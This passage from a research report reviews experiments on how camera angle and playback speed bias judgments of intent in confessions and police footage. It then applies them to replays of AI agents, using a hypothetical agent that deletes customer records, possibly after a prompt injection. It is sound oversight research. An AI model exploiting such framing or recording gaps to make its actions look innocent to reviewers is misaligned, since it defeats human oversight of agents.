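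Nobody knows for certain whether Page was innocent, but Peter Reilly was, so his case allows an independent check on viewers' judgments, which is rare in this field. Reilly confessed to killing his mother, and a court convicted him of manslaughter, but two years later new evidence showed that he could not have done it. When the researchers staged his trial, viewers of the interrogator-focus confession were less likely to think him guilty than viewers of the other two versions, so their judgments were more accurate.

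But a camera angle that made every confession look coerced would have done just as well in Reilly's case. Lassiter and colleagues acknowledge that to show interrogator focus improves accuracy, an experiment must include guilty people who confessed truthfully and find that viewers still believe them. Until someone runs that experiment, equal focus is the more cautious choice.

Many existing recordings show only the suspect, and a court's only remedy may be an instruction to the jury. In the Page trial, some jurors were told to consider whether the confession was reliable and had been fairly obtained, and others were also told to ignore the camera's perspective. The instruction came either before the confession or at the end of the trial. With no instruction, 38% of suspect-focus viewers and 11% of equal-focus viewers voted guilty. Averaged over the four instructed groups, the figures were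 29% and 16%.

The gap was about half as large among people who had received an instruction, but with so few people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers reported that instructions did not mitigate the bias, but their experiment could not establish this. The results are compatible with instructions having no effect and with instructions removing the gap entirely.

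Elek, Ware and Ratcliff (2012), in *Knowing when the camera lies*, had more success with a different kind of instruction. They based it on the idea that people can correct for a bias only if they know its direction and rough size, which are both missing from an instruction like "Do not let the camera influence you". Of 156 mock jurors, those who received the fuller instruction before watching a suspect-focus confession judged the suspect more leniently than those who did not, but only when the confession was false.

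A court would want exactly that result, but it is surprising enough to need more than one experiment, because an instruction about camera angles contains no information about whether a particular suspect is lying. Perhaps the instruction led people to examine the interrogations more closely and notice flaws in the false confessions. Or the true confessions that the researchers happened to choose may have been so convincing that nothing would have made people doubt them. Testing more confessions of each kind would show which explanation is right. The result still gives some support to the instruction that the New Jersey court proposed for slow motion, because that instruction also states which way people are likely to err.

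### Tests by other research groups

Lassiter's laboratory at Ohio University produced most of this evidence. Its ten experiments with sample sizes given above had about 1,200 participants in total, mostly students at that university. Just over half of the participants watched some version of Bradley Page's confession. If something about Page's interrogation makes it unusually sensitive to camera angle, that would affect six of the ten experiments.

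An early independent test came from Sweden. Landström, Af Hjelmsäter and Granhag (2007), in *The camera perspective bias*, used a real half-hour interview in which a masked man confessed to a very serious crime to a well-known journalist. Three cameras recorded the interview, and a different group of 32 adults watched each recording. Those who saw only the suspect found the confession significantly more reliable than those who saw only the interviewer. This supports the general idea that the camera's direction matters, but it does not exactly replicate the usual finding, because the viewers were judging whether the man was telling the truth, and nobody suspected the journalist of forcing him to confess.

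Yamasaki and colleagues ran a mock trial in Japan in which the verdict depended on intent, so it is closer to this report's main question. A mother leaves her young son in a car outside a pachinko parlour while she gambles, and he dies of heatstroke. She first denies that she meant to kill him, then admits it under questioning, then denies it again in court. Forty-eight students each saw one of four half-hour recordings of the questioning. The camera focused either on the suspect or on both people, and the interrogator either pressed for a confession or followed the PEACE model, which aims to gather information and lets the suspect talk freely.

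In the Japanese study, suspect-focus viewers rated the confession as more voluntary than equal-focus viewers did (4.9 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Unlike the Ohio students, they also found it more credible (4.8 against 3.8). The Japanese credibility result is less dependable because each group had only 24 people, but this and the Swedish result leave open the possibility that the camera sometimes also affects whether viewers believe a confession.

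The camera did not reliably change the students' conclusion about intent. Right after watching the recording, 21 of the 24 suspect-focus viewers and 20 of the 24 equal-focus viewers thought the mother had meant to kill her son. The style of questioning mattered more. After the PEACE interview, 96% reached that conclusion, compared with 75% after the more aggressive one. Yamasaki and colleagues conclude that deliberation led by a judge did not correct the camera's influence. Their main evidence is that suspect-focus viewers later rated the recorded confession as more influential in their decision than equal-focus viewers did (5.7 against 4.7). The students did not rate voluntariness again after deliberating, so we don't know whether the discussion changed those ratings.

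More recently, *Replicating Camera Perspective Bias in the Japanese Justice System* (Tanda, Naka and Kawahara, 2024) found no sign of the bias in two experiments designed to be large enough to detect it. A smaller study in 2018 had given inconsistent results. One experiment reused the material from that study, and the other attempted to replicate the 1986 experiment in the two-picture format that Japanese police use. The lack of bias is unexpected because, in an earlier experiment on this format cited by Yamasaki and colleagues, viewers looked mostly at the suspect in the larger picture.

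This could mean that two-picture displays prevent the bias, since viewers who can always see the interrogator may keep him in mind even while they watch the suspect. It could equally mean that the bias is weaker than the Ohio experiments suggest. To separate these explanations, researchers could show people from the same population a single suspect-focus picture and the two-picture version of one interrogation. If the bias appeared only with the single picture, police forces would have an inexpensive remedy that keeps a clear view of the suspect's face.

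Outside the interrogation room, the effect is even harder to find. A Ritsumeikan University project that ran from 2019 to 2023 looked for it in recordings of everyday conversation but could not consistently confirm it, according to *The Influence of Camera Perspective on the Judgment of Voluntariness*, a summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research. The project found hints of the effect when people rated coercion separately from spontaneity. Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield found no camera perspective bias in judgments of a routine encounter between police and a citizen, although they cite an earlier experiment by Park and Pyo that did find one in interrogations. In the routine encounter, viewers' existing beliefs about the legitimacy of the police affected their judgments more than the camera did.

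The failures may have occurred because it is fairly clear who is doing what in a routine encounter or a friendly chat, so camera direction may have little effect on whom viewers hold responsible. An interrogation that ends in a disputed confession is much more ambiguous. If this difference explains the failures, camera direction should matter most in the cases where a court most needs help from the recording. There is still too little independent evidence to be sure, and no later replication has repeated the simplest Ohio comparison, one suspect-focus view against one equal-focus view, with several different interrogations and a few hundred viewers.

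## What happens when the camera shows the actor's own view?

A body-worn camera keeps its wearer mostly out of the picture, much as an interrogator-focus recording does with the suspect. Police officers usually wear the camera on the chest, where it films the people in front of them but little of the officers except a passing hand or arm. A dashboard camera films the officer from the patrol car. If viewers assign more responsibility to whoever stands out on the screen (illusory causation), an officer's action should look less deliberate on body-camera footage than on dashboard footage of the same event.

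Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) tested this in eight experiments with 2,119 people, reported in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*. Eugene Caruso had also led the original slow-motion experiments. Overall, people who saw the body-camera view rated the wearer's actions as less intentional than people who saw other versions, by about 0.6 standard deviations (*r* = 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38). If you picked one viewer at random from each group, the body-camera viewer would give the lower rating about two times in three.

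The researchers also checked how much the two kinds of footage differ in practice by having people code 393 police videos from YouTube. Some part of the officer was visible 37% of the time in the average body-camera video, compared with 54% in the average dashboard video. Each appearance lasted about 16 seconds on body cameras and 77 seconds on dashboard cameras. Body-camera footage also doesn't show exactly what the officer saw. *Law and (rec)order*, a paper on how such footage affects memory, notes that an officer may have perceived details that a chest-mounted camera misses.

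### Two shootings, a car window and a staged bump

In one experiment, 250 people watched videos of three real police incidents, all from body cameras or all from dashboard cameras. Two were shootings, and in the third an officer broke a suspect's car window. Body-camera viewers rated the officers' actions as less intentional than dashboard-camera viewers did (5.10 against 5.61 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). They also assigned less blame (by 0.63 standard deviations) and recommended less punishment (by 0.76). If the camera reduced punishment only by making the actions look less intentional, its effect on punishment should have been smaller than its effect on intent, so it probably influenced punishment in some other way too.

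For a more controlled comparison, the researchers staged a scene in which one person bumps into another. Cameras on the actors' chests and a third camera three metres away recorded the same bump. A short clip beforehand showed viewers which actor was which. With male actors, the average intent rating was 2.66 from the body camera and 3.25 from the outside camera. With female actors, it was 2.79 and 3.58. The article gives the difference for female actors as 0.29 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.49. All four averages are below the midpoint of 4, so viewers leaned towards seeing the bump as an accident with either camera, and more so with the body camera.

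### Do viewers side with the wearer?

A body camera puts viewers in the officer's place, so they might excuse him as they would excuse themselves. Turner and colleagues tested this explanation twice, once with the car window video and once with one of the shooting videos.

The researchers first asked some of 348 viewers to imagine what the officer was thinking. If body-camera viewers already do this, the instruction should mainly affect dashboard viewers and narrow the gap between the groups. Instead, the gap was 0.82 points with the instruction and 0.56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.45).

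The other test relied on the idea that people need excuses only when something has gone wrong. Some of the 260 viewers learned that the broken glass had injured a baby and that the man who was shot was an innocent father of two. The gap between cameras was 0.47 points for these viewers and 0.23 for the rest. The difference was in the direction that excuse-making predicts, but it was not significant (*p* = 0.31). The margin of error was nearly half a point either way, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Neither test supports the excuse-making explanation, but only the first is much evidence against it.

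Some evidence also supports it. *Camera point-of-view exacerbates racial bias in viewers of police use of force* reports that body-camera footage increased viewers' bias against dark-skinned citizens, and that identification with the officer statistically accounted for the increase. But viewers may have identified with an officer because they rated him as fair. Siding with the wearer might also affect ratings of fairness without affecting judgments of intent.

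### Showing and hiding the wearer's limbs

If body cameras lower ratings of intent because they hide the actor, showing more of the actor should raise the ratings. Turner and colleagues tested this by filming four everyday acts: tipping over a cup, dropping a magazine, kicking over a bin and pulling down a stuffed animal. A camera on the actor's chest did not show the actor's limbs, one on the shoulder showed the arms or feet, and a third view showed the whole actor from outside. The researchers compared these versions with 308 people, then repeated the comparison with 425 people and an extra version that added the actor's name and photograph to the chest-camera clip.

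| What viewers saw | Average intent, 308 viewers | Average intent, 425 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer's view, limbs hidden | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| Wearer's view, limbs hidden, with name and photograph | not tested | 5.48 |
| Wearer's view, arms or feet visible | 6.46 | 6.58 |
| Whole actor from outside | 6.40 | 6.61 |

Once the limbs were visible, the wearer's view produced the same ratings as the outside view. Seeing an event from the actor's position therefore does not lower perceived intent by itself. The name and photograph made almost no difference, which the researchers had not expected. (One sentence in the article says that this version scored higher than the one with visible limbs, but the averages show the reverse.)

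The actors in these clips rehearsed their movements and performed them on purpose, so unlike with most footage in this field, we know the right answer. Hiding the limbs made viewers' judgments less accurate. But none of the clips showed an accident, so we can't tell whether seeing the limbs helps people distinguish deliberate acts from accidental ones or just makes every act look more deliberate.

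Turner and colleagues explain the results by visual salience: viewers pay less attention to someone they can't see. Missing evidence explains the results at least as well, and may also contribute to the camera's effect in interrogations. If a cup falls over with no hand in view, the wearer might have knocked it by accident, whereas seeing a hand push it rules out most accidents. A photograph of the wearer reminds viewers that someone is there but doesn't show how the cup fell. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest that moving arms may give cues to the actor's state of mind that a still face doesn't. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show the wearer's arms for most of the clip but not when the cup falls. The answer would also matter for screen recordings of AI agents, which show what the agent acted on but no body.

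Across all 26 videos in the eight experiments, the share of time the actor was visible predicted the intent ratings, and once this was accounted for, the type of camera made no detectable difference. In the model, ratings differ by about 1.45 points between an actor who is never visible and one who is always visible. The two cameras in the YouTube videos differed by only 17 percentage points in visibility, which would imply a gap of about a quarter of a point. That estimate is rough. The overall figure probably also overstates the effect in police work, because hiding the limbs in the everyday acts lowered ratings by nearly a full standard deviation, while the other six experiments found differences of 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

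### Less intent but more indictments

In the last experiment, participants made legal decisions. In the United States, a grand jury often decides whether to indict a police officer, which means sending the case to trial. Turner and colleagues gave a real police report to 203 people in Chicago who were eligible for jury service. An officer had knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic, and the startled driver had accelerated and crashed. Some participants only read the report, while others also watched 70 seconds of footage from one of the two cameras.

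| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intent rating | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73.4% | 48.6% | 70.6% |
| Would indict for battery | 75.9% | 52.8% | 69.1% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 75.9% | 48.6% | 60.3% |
| Would indict for official misconduct | 78.5% | 65.3% | 79.4% |

Of the two groups who saw video, body-camera viewers saw less intent and were less willing to indict, which fits the earlier results. The differences on official misconduct were not statistically significant. The voting rule could widen such a gap between groups, as it did in the slow-motion simulation. If nine of 16 votes are enough to indict, the individual rates for assault imply that about 36% of randomly drawn juries would indict after seeing body-camera footage and 93% after seeing dashboard footage.

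People who only read the report saw the least intent of all, yet they were much more willing to indict than body-camera viewers. Across the experiment, intent ratings only weakly predicted decisions to indict (*p* = 0.06). Adding body-camera footage to the report raised perceived intent, which is evidence against any claim that body cameras lower it in absolute terms.

Turner and colleagues suspect that readers imagined something different from what the video showed. A reader who pictures an officer hammering on the glass may want a trial without believing that he meant to cause a crash. If the footage showed an ordinary knock, it would have changed people's beliefs about what happened, and so about how much the officer was to blame, separately from their beliefs about what he intended.

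In *Everybody has an Angle*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Korva (2022) found a similar pattern with more people. In one study, 576 students read a summary of an officer's trial for assault causing bodily harm and saw either no video, one of three camera views, or all three. The reported odds ratios imply that about 36% of those without video found the officer guilty, compared with 8% of body-camera viewers, 13% of bystander-camera viewers, 10% of security-camera viewers and 9% of those who saw all three. People without video also recommended harsher punishment, although they were less confident in their verdicts.

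Seeing the Ottawa video helped the officer, probably because it showed him following correct procedure. Footage can also count against an officer. In a mock trial based on another real case, described in UIC Today's *Jurors respond negatively to police overreactions to Black Americans*, people who saw body-camera footage found the officer more culpable than people who read a transcript. Whether video helps or harms an officer seems to depend on how his conduct compares with what people would imagine from a written account.

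A recent experiment with pictures confirms that people separate intent from blame. Jakubowska, Fortin and colleagues (2026), in *Blame through my eyes*, showed people 27 scenes in which one person harms another and asked them to imagine being the victim. Among 119 adults from the general public, the correlation between each person's ratings of intent and blame averaged 0.60. The two usually rise together, but a reviewer can't safely infer one from the other.

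### Police force from several angles

When an officer uses force, the dispute is usually about whether he was justified, because nobody doubts that he meant to fire or to grab an arm. Experiments on justification have found much less consistent effects of camera angle.

Boivin and colleagues (2017), in *The body-worn camera perspective bias*, showed people body-camera or surveillance-camera footage of a staged incident in which an officer shoots a man who is threatening him with a baseball bat. The camera view made no reliable difference to the judgments of 231 people at a Montreal university, mostly students. Among 202 police cadets, 32% of body-camera viewers thought the officer had fired too early, compared with 18% of surveillance-camera viewers. But fewer body-camera viewers thought he should not have fired at all (11% against 21%), so the total share who faulted the shot was similar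 (43% against 39%). Body-camera viewers were also less likely to want him to receive extra training (17% against 28%) or a promotion (11% against 22%).

The researchers think the body camera made the attacker look further away, which would explain the complaints about timing. This explanation doesn't depend on how visible the officer was. They also conclude that the camera affects trained viewers more. However, the cadets watched on a large screen in groups of up to 18, while the students watched alone with headphones, so training was not the only difference.

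The Ottawa researchers got the same null result with students. In *What do you see* (Korva, Bennell and colleagues, 2022), 330 students watched a staged arrest in which a man pulls away from an officer, falls, hits his head and has a seizure. Their ratings of whether the officer's actions were justified and his force reasonable did not differ reliably between the body-camera, bystander and security-camera views. Prior attitudes mattered more. In the bystander view, students who trusted the police to be lawful and fair judged the officer more favourably than those who did not, but trust made no such difference in the body-camera view. This finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs another test, but it suggests that viewers do not automatically give an officer the benefit of the doubt when they watch body-camera footage.

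The direction of the effect can even reverse from one incident to another. In *Content and Container* (Boivin, Bernier and colleagues, 2022), 216 people watched three staged incidents. When an officer struck a man with a baton during a domestic dispute, 48% of body-camera viewers wanted the officer retrained, compared with 27% of surveillance-camera viewers. When officers shot a man armed with a knife in a park, 47% of body-camera viewers thought the level of force was appropriate, compared with 33% of surveillance-camera viewers. In the third incident, which involved an axe at the roadside, approval did not differ between the body camera and a bystander's phone. Six of 30 comparisons between cameras were significant at the study's threshold of *p* < 0.10, but chance alone would produce about three, so the evidence for any one of these differences is weak.

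Sound may help explain why the Canadian results are less consistent than those of Turner and colleagues, who muted all their clips. With sound, viewers can still hear an off-camera officer giving orders or trying to calm somebody down, which keeps him in their minds and gives them evidence of his intent. Kalle and Hammock (2019), in *Bias in video evidence*, also used silent footage and, according to Boivin and colleagues, found that viewers judged the officer more favourably when the camera focused on the citizen. Nobody seems to have played the same body-camera clip with and without its original sound to see whether the gap changes. Body cameras usually record sound, so that experiment would show how far the silent results apply to actual cases.

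Warnings have not helped so far. According to Korva and colleagues, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2019) found in *Look there!* that body-camera viewers judged an officer more favourably than surveillance-camera viewers did, and that telling people about the bias did not reduce it. A warning also made no difference in the Ottawa experiment, but camera angle had no overall effect there, so there was no overall bias to correct. A more specific instruction, which asks viewers to consider what is missing from the scene, may narrow the gap between body-camera and dashboard viewers, according to pilot data that Granot and Igliozzi (2023) report in *Psychological perspectives on the presentation of video evidence*.

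A second camera can show some of what a body camera misses. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who saw both views rated the officer about as favourably as those who saw only the surveillance footage, and less favourably than those who saw only the body-camera footage. In the Ottawa trial study, the extra views helped the officer. People who saw all three views rated his credibility at 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.5 among those who saw only the body-camera footage, which did not clearly show what he was doing when the man fell.

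## How could speed and framing distort the review of an agent's replay?

Body camera footage occasionally shows the officer's arm, but an AI agent has no body to film. Its session replay shows only the screen it worked on and whatever the developers of the replay software chose to add. The developers also choose which parts of the run to keep and how fast to play them. There is no well-known experiment in which people watched the same run at different speeds, or with different framing, and then judged what the agent meant to do. The effects on reviewers suggested here are therefore predictions from research on people and robots.

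### How developers build a replay

Some tools make a continuous video of an agent's run. agent-browser's *Video Recording* describes one for agents that control a web browser. It repeats the latest frame until the page changes, so the video lasts as long as the run did. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, also captures a new frame only when the screen changes, and timestamps each one.

Browserbase switched to this method in January 2026, according to its *Session Recordings* (2026). Its earlier software saved each page's code and a list of changes, then rebuilt the page when somebody pressed play. The company found that these reconstructions often looked right at first glance but were wrong. Someone who opened a replay days later might see current data instead of what had been on the screen during the run.

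Many tools shorten the parts of a replay where the agent is waiting. According to *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, Warp's software cuts the stretches in which the agent was planning, idle or waiting for the network, and plays the rest at normal speed. Recast's *Speed Control* lists another tool's defaults, which play clicks and typing at normal speed, page loads and network waits at twice that speed, and idle time at four times. Viewers can also speed up replays themselves. The standard player for rrweb, a library for rebuilding pages, offers 1, 2, 4 and 8 times normal speed and a switch that skips inactive periods, but no slow-motion setting by default.

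A slideshow can slow an action down even if nobody chose slow motion. For agents built with its Copilot Studio software, Microsoft stores a series of screenshots that the reviewer clicks through. Browser Use, an open-source program for running web agents, can turn a run into an animated slideshow. In one published copy of its code, each picture stays up for 3 seconds by default, however long the step took. The developers say they chose the slideshow's timing for readability.

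Replay tools also differ in what they show alongside the screen. The slideshow code puts the user's task on an opening image and prints the model's next goal over each screenshot. Microsoft lists the instructions and the time of each action, but keeps the model's reasoning in a separate view. Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents* describes a recording synchronized with a log of calls to the model. Warp shows its videos inside the agent's conversation, but also attaches them to proposed code changes, where a reviewer may watch one without reading the conversation.

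Agents make some of the editing decisions too. In both Warp's software and the example in OpenHands' *Browser Session Recording*, the agent starts and stops its own recording, so it influences where the clip begins and ends. Warp discards the recording if somebody cancels the conversation during recording, so a user who stops an agent halfway through something alarming would lose the video of it.

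Developers often design these videos with demonstrations in mind. *Video Recording*, written for the widely used browser-automation tool Playwright, recommends video for demos, documentation and bug reports, and a detailed log of actions and network traffic for debugging. Warp calls a video of a bug unambiguous because the bug is either visible or not. That's reasonable for establishing what happened, but a reviewer investigating a deletion also wants to know why it happened.

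### What the gap between two clicks measures

Viewers may read a pause before a click as time the agent spent deciding. But the pause has several parts:

gap between actions = model computation + network delay + page loading + waits set by the developer

Only the model's computation is directly connected with deliberation. Even the time this takes depends on the hardware, how busy the hardware is, and how much text the model writes before it acts.

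The other parts can easily be just as long. Browser Use's *All Parameters* lists a default wait of 0.5 seconds between actions, plus further waits for the page and the network to settle. Another Browser Use settings list gives 0.1 seconds. An agent could make the same decisions under either setting, but every gap would be 0.4 seconds longer with the 0.5-second wait.

Long pauses can also have mundane causes. When a model's provider rejects a request because it has received too many, Browser Use typically tries about five times, with growing delays, before it switches to a backup model, and nothing happens on the screen in the meantime. A reviewer who sees half a minute of stillness before a deletion might think the agent was deciding whether to delete, when it was waiting to retry a rejected request.

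A short gap doesn't always mean a quick decision either. Browser Use lets the model specify up to four actions in one output and carries them out in order until the page changes. An agent that fills in four boxes in quick succession may have decided on all four at once, some time earlier. Developers also sometimes add pauses for the audience. The agent-browser instructions suggest adding short waits before clicks, half a second in the example, if a person will watch the video. These waits give viewers time to follow, but they also make the agent seem to look at each page before it acts.

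### One deletion at five speeds

Suppose again that an agent whose job is to free up space on a shared drive deletes a folder of customer records. It selects the folder and clicks "Delete" 12 seconds later. A dialog opens, warning that the deletion is permanent, and the agent clicks "Confirm" 0.4 seconds after the dialog appears. The table shows how long each interval would last in different replays.

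| Version of the replay | The 12 seconds before "Delete" | The 0.4 seconds with the warning on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time video | 12 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Idle time at 4 times normal speed | 3 seconds | 0.4 seconds, or 0.1 if the software counts it as idle |
| Waits cut | Almost nothing | 0.4 seconds or less |
| Everything at 8 times normal speed | 1.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Slideshow with 3 seconds per step | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |

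The slideshow slows the warning by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5, compared with 4 in the football experiments. But it also speeds up the wait, shortening it from 12 seconds to 3. Both pictures therefore stay on screen for the same time, although the wait lasted 30 times as long as the warning. A viewer of ordinary slow motion can work out the real duration by dividing the clip's length by a single factor. The slideshow has no such factor, so the reviewer needs timestamps to work out how long each part of the run took.

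The next table compares what three explanations from the human experiments predict for these versions: how much time seems to pass, the tendency to see more of a mind in things that move at a human pace, and the way fast playback can make actions look more skilled.

| Explanation | Real-time video | Waits cut | Slideshow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt time | Plenty of time to plan, almost none to reconsider | Little time for either | A few seconds for each |
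| Human pace | "Confirm" comes too quickly for a person, so less of a mind | The whole run looks too quick, so less of a mind | Steady and unhurried, so more of a mind |
| Apparent skill | Long waits may look unsure | Fluent, so the result may look more intended | Hardly any movement to judge |

Under both the felt-time and human-pace explanations, the confirmation should look more deliberate in the slideshow than in the real-time video. The reviewer has time to read the warning, notice the "Cancel" button and wonder why the agent didn't click it, and could easily assume that the agent had the same opportunity. This is a guess, because the experiments slowed down movement and a slideshow contains only still pictures. Some reviewers may treat the slideshow like printed pages and not think about time at all.

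Cutting the waits from the replay could have opposite effects, depending on which explanation is right. If reviewers feel that less time passed, the deletion should look less planned. But a fluent run of clicks might make the agent seem to have known exactly what it was doing. The ratings of sped-up surgery are a reason to take this second possibility seriously.

Real-time replay can also mislead. A person can't read and weigh a warning in 0.4 seconds, so a reviewer may conclude that the agent confirmed without taking the warning in. But a model doesn't read a screen line by line as a person does. If the software took a screenshot of the dialog and sent it to the model before the click, the warning was part of the model's input, however brief the gap. If one output had already specified both clicks, and the software didn't count the dialog as a change of page, the model never received the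 warning, and it wouldn't have even if a slow network had kept the dialog on screen for ten seconds.

So the reviewer needs to know whether the software called the model between the opening of the dialog and the click, and can't tell this from the replay at any speed. If both clicks belonged to one step, the slideshow might have only one picture for the two of them and leave out the warning completely. The reviewer would see the folder, and then see that it was gone.

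### A missing pointer and an added one

A bare screen recording hides the agent much as a body camera hides its wearer, so it probably also makes the agent's actions look less intentional. Videos from agent-browser normally show no pointer, and BrowserOS, a browser that keeps a history of what agents do in it, doesn't record cursor movements. In the deletion example, a reviewer would see the folder change colour, a dialog appear and the folder vanish, and might first suspect a software fault.

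Adding a pointer should have the opposite effect. Warp's software draws ripples where the agent clicked and trails where the pointer moved, and it labels keyboard shortcuts. Cua, another tool for recording agents, can zoom in around each action. Some of these additions are useful evidence. For example, if the list of files refreshed just before the click, a ripple shows which line the click landed on, helping a reviewer recognise a misplaced click.

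The pointer's path is much less informative. An agent using agent-browser can click a button by naming it, without moving a pointer across the screen. An optional setting draws an animated pointer for viewers, and if that pointer glides to "Confirm", the agent may appear to be aiming at the button.

The effect may be weaker than in the body-camera experiments, though, because a pointer rules out fewer other explanations than a visible arm could. Someone reviewing an agent's run usually already knows that the agent was operating the screen.

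### Captions and the words for an action

Some replays include the agent's own commentary. In *Introducing Browser Recording for Mastra Agents*, Scanlon (2026) presents a tool that lets agents caption their recordings with phrases such as "entering email address". He describes the captions as a running trace of the agent's reasoning, but that phrase gives only the action, not the reason for it.

Captions could still raise perceived intent, because the reviewer judges the action as the caption describes it. "Deleting customer records" makes the loss of the records look like the goal, while "Removing folders unused for a year" describes the same click but suggests that the agent took its instructions literally. First-person captions ("I'm deleting this folder") might add to the effect. In the cartoon experiments, calling the triangles people sometimes raised perceived intent.

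It matters when the agent wrote the text shown in a replay. The goal in Browser Use's slideshow comes from the same model output as the action, so the model wrote it before the action had any result. Browser Use's *browser-use/browser-harness v0.1.6* announces a newer kind of video that condenses hours of work into a short film, with subtitles that explain mistakes and corrections. Mistakes can only be explained after they are discovered, so those subtitles must be at least partly written afterward. They may be accurate, but they are weaker evidence of what the agent was trying to do when it clicked. Even a goal written beforehand may not match the computation that produced the click.

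### A replay without the prompt

A replay that leaves out what prompted the agent resembles a suspect-focus recording, which barely shows the detective. The user might have told the agent to "delete everything nobody has opened for a year", or a web page might have contained text written to make agents delete files, an attack known as prompt injection. A reviewer who sees neither is likely to hold the agent more responsible.

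Some recording methods lose this kind of text. Cloudflare's *Session recording*, updated in September 2026, explains that the company's replays mask the contents of all input fields by default and omit anything in a frame embedded from another site. An instruction typed into a form, or a malicious one inside an embedded document, would appear only as a blank, while the agent's response to it would remain visible.

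Browser tabs can cause a similar problem. Browserbase puts up to ten tabs on one shared timeline, so a reviewer can check what was in one tab when the agent clicked in another. BrowserOS gives each tab its own recording with its own start time. If an email in one tab led to the deletion in another, a reviewer who watches them separately may not know which came first. Zooming in on the "Confirm" button can also push a prompt out of view.

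The comparison with interrogations is only partly right, because viewers of a suspect-focus recording can still hear the detective's questions, while a reviewer of a Cloudflare recording may have no trace of the text. Blaming the agent is then a reasonable mistake. The closer parallel is a replay that shows the instruction in a separate view from the pictures. The reviewer has access to everything they need, but the agent's actions take up the screen.

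Displaying the instruction prominently can also bias the reviewer. Browser Use's slideshow opens with the user's task in large letters, which may lead the reviewer to interpret everything the agent does next as carrying out that task. This could make it harder to notice if the agent was pursuing an aim that nobody had given it.

### When the predictions pull in opposite directions

A bare recording often lacks both the pointer and the instruction. The missing pointer should make the deletion look less intentional, and the missing instruction should make the agent look more responsible for it. The same reviewer could be misled in both ways, because responsibility and intent are separate judgments. The reviewer might report that the agent deleted the records on its own initiative but by accident, when it had correctly carried out a careless order.

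The steady pace and printed goals of Browser Use's slideshow should raise perceived intent, but its still pictures should lower it because they show little of the agent in action. The opening picture of the task may lead reviewers to assign more responsibility to the user.

The human experiments don't establish whether the effect of the missing pointer would outweigh that of the slow pace. Hiding an actor's limbs changed ratings of intent much more than slowing basketball fouls did, which suggests that it would. But those results come from different people judging different events, and neither event resembles a click on a dialog box.

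### What viewers make of a robot's pauses

The closest direct evidence on timing comes from robot arms, which, like AI agents, are controlled by computers. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) filmed an arm carrying a cup along the same path and varied only the timing. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words. "Careful", "cautious" and "deliberate" were among the most common words for the slow versions but not for the fast ones. "Deliberate" here probably meant unhurried rather than intentional.

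In a second experiment, 40 people rated four versions of the robot's movement, slow or fast and with or without a pause. The pause made the robot seem less competent, less confident and less natural. Faster movement made it seem more confident but had no clear effect on competence. Viewers commented that a pausing robot seemed to be "planning", uncertain or trying to locate something. The pause didn't make the whole movement longer, so the viewers were reacting to how the time was distributed. This suggests that which gaps a replay keeps could matter as much as its total length.

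Zhou and colleagues also proposed a formula for how viewers get from a pause to a lack of confidence. It assumes that viewers treat the robot as gathering information while it works, and as gathering it faster when it is still:

final certainty = initial certainty + the sum of [time × *o* / (1 + *r* × speed)]

Here *o* is the information the robot gains per second at rest, and *r* determines how much movement reduces that gain. With the best-fitting value, *r* = 100, an arm turning at one radian per second gains only about 1% as much information per second as a stationary one. The model also assumes that the robot tries to balance certainty against speed. A robot that starts out certain has little reason to stop, so a viewer who sees it stop infers that it wasn't certain.

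The model's predictions correlated well with the average ratings of confidence (0.86, against about 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random data). But there were only eight averages, and the researchers chose three of the model's values to fit them. If viewers reason this way, they will often be wrong about software agents. The inference works only if the actor stops because it is uncertain, and an agent may pause because a server is overloaded.

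In a more recent study, a pause seemed to have the opposite effect. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, had a robot arm move a piece in a board game in which players hide whether they want to lose a piece. Ten people watched the arm in person and on video. In person, the arm seemed more intelligent when it stopped for 2 seconds before lifting the piece than when it stopped for 0.2 seconds. On video, that effect wasn't significant. In the only result directly about intent, a faster withdrawal of the arm, seen on video, made the robot seem keener for its opponent to take the piece.

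None of this is strong evidence. Each of six altered movements received seven ratings, which makes 42 comparisons for the live robot and 42 for the video. In each set, chance alone would put about two comparisons below *p* = 0.05 and about four below *p* = 0.1. Tashiro and colleagues report two and five for the live robot, and one and three for the video. Their conclusion that people respond less to timing on video may be right, but these counts are about what we would expect if timing had no effect.

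The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is more convincing, and it supports the idea that people read a machine's pauses as signs of thought. It doesn't show whether this makes them judge the machine more or less harshly. A pause might make a deletion look planned, or it might make the agent look confused and therefore more likely to have made a mistake. Neither study measured whether people thought the robot had done something harmful on purpose.

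### AI models as reviewers

People watch only a small share of recordings, about 8% among Browserbase's customers, and an AI model could watch the rest. PostHog's *Multimodal models need video. We froze time to give it to them* describes a system in which a model watches recordings of people using websites. PostHog's engineers rebuilt each session as a video because they found that models couldn't make sense of the raw list of page changes.

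PostHog's early version played the session at 8 times normal speed while another program captured the screen. When the computers were busy, some videos froze for several seconds and others skipped parts of the session. A freeze on the deletion warning would have shown the model a long pause that never happened. The version used since March 2026 waits for each picture before moving on, so the same session always produces the same video.

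There is some older evidence that features useful for judging a video's speed also help a computer tell accidents from intentional actions. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2019) describes a collection of more than 20,000 clips of people's mishaps and a neural network trained to judge a clip's speed. The network then used what it had learned to classify moments as intentional, unintentional or in between. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 48% for a network without that training and 33% for guessing. This doesn't show that changing a clip's speed would change how the network classifies it, and today's models are very different.

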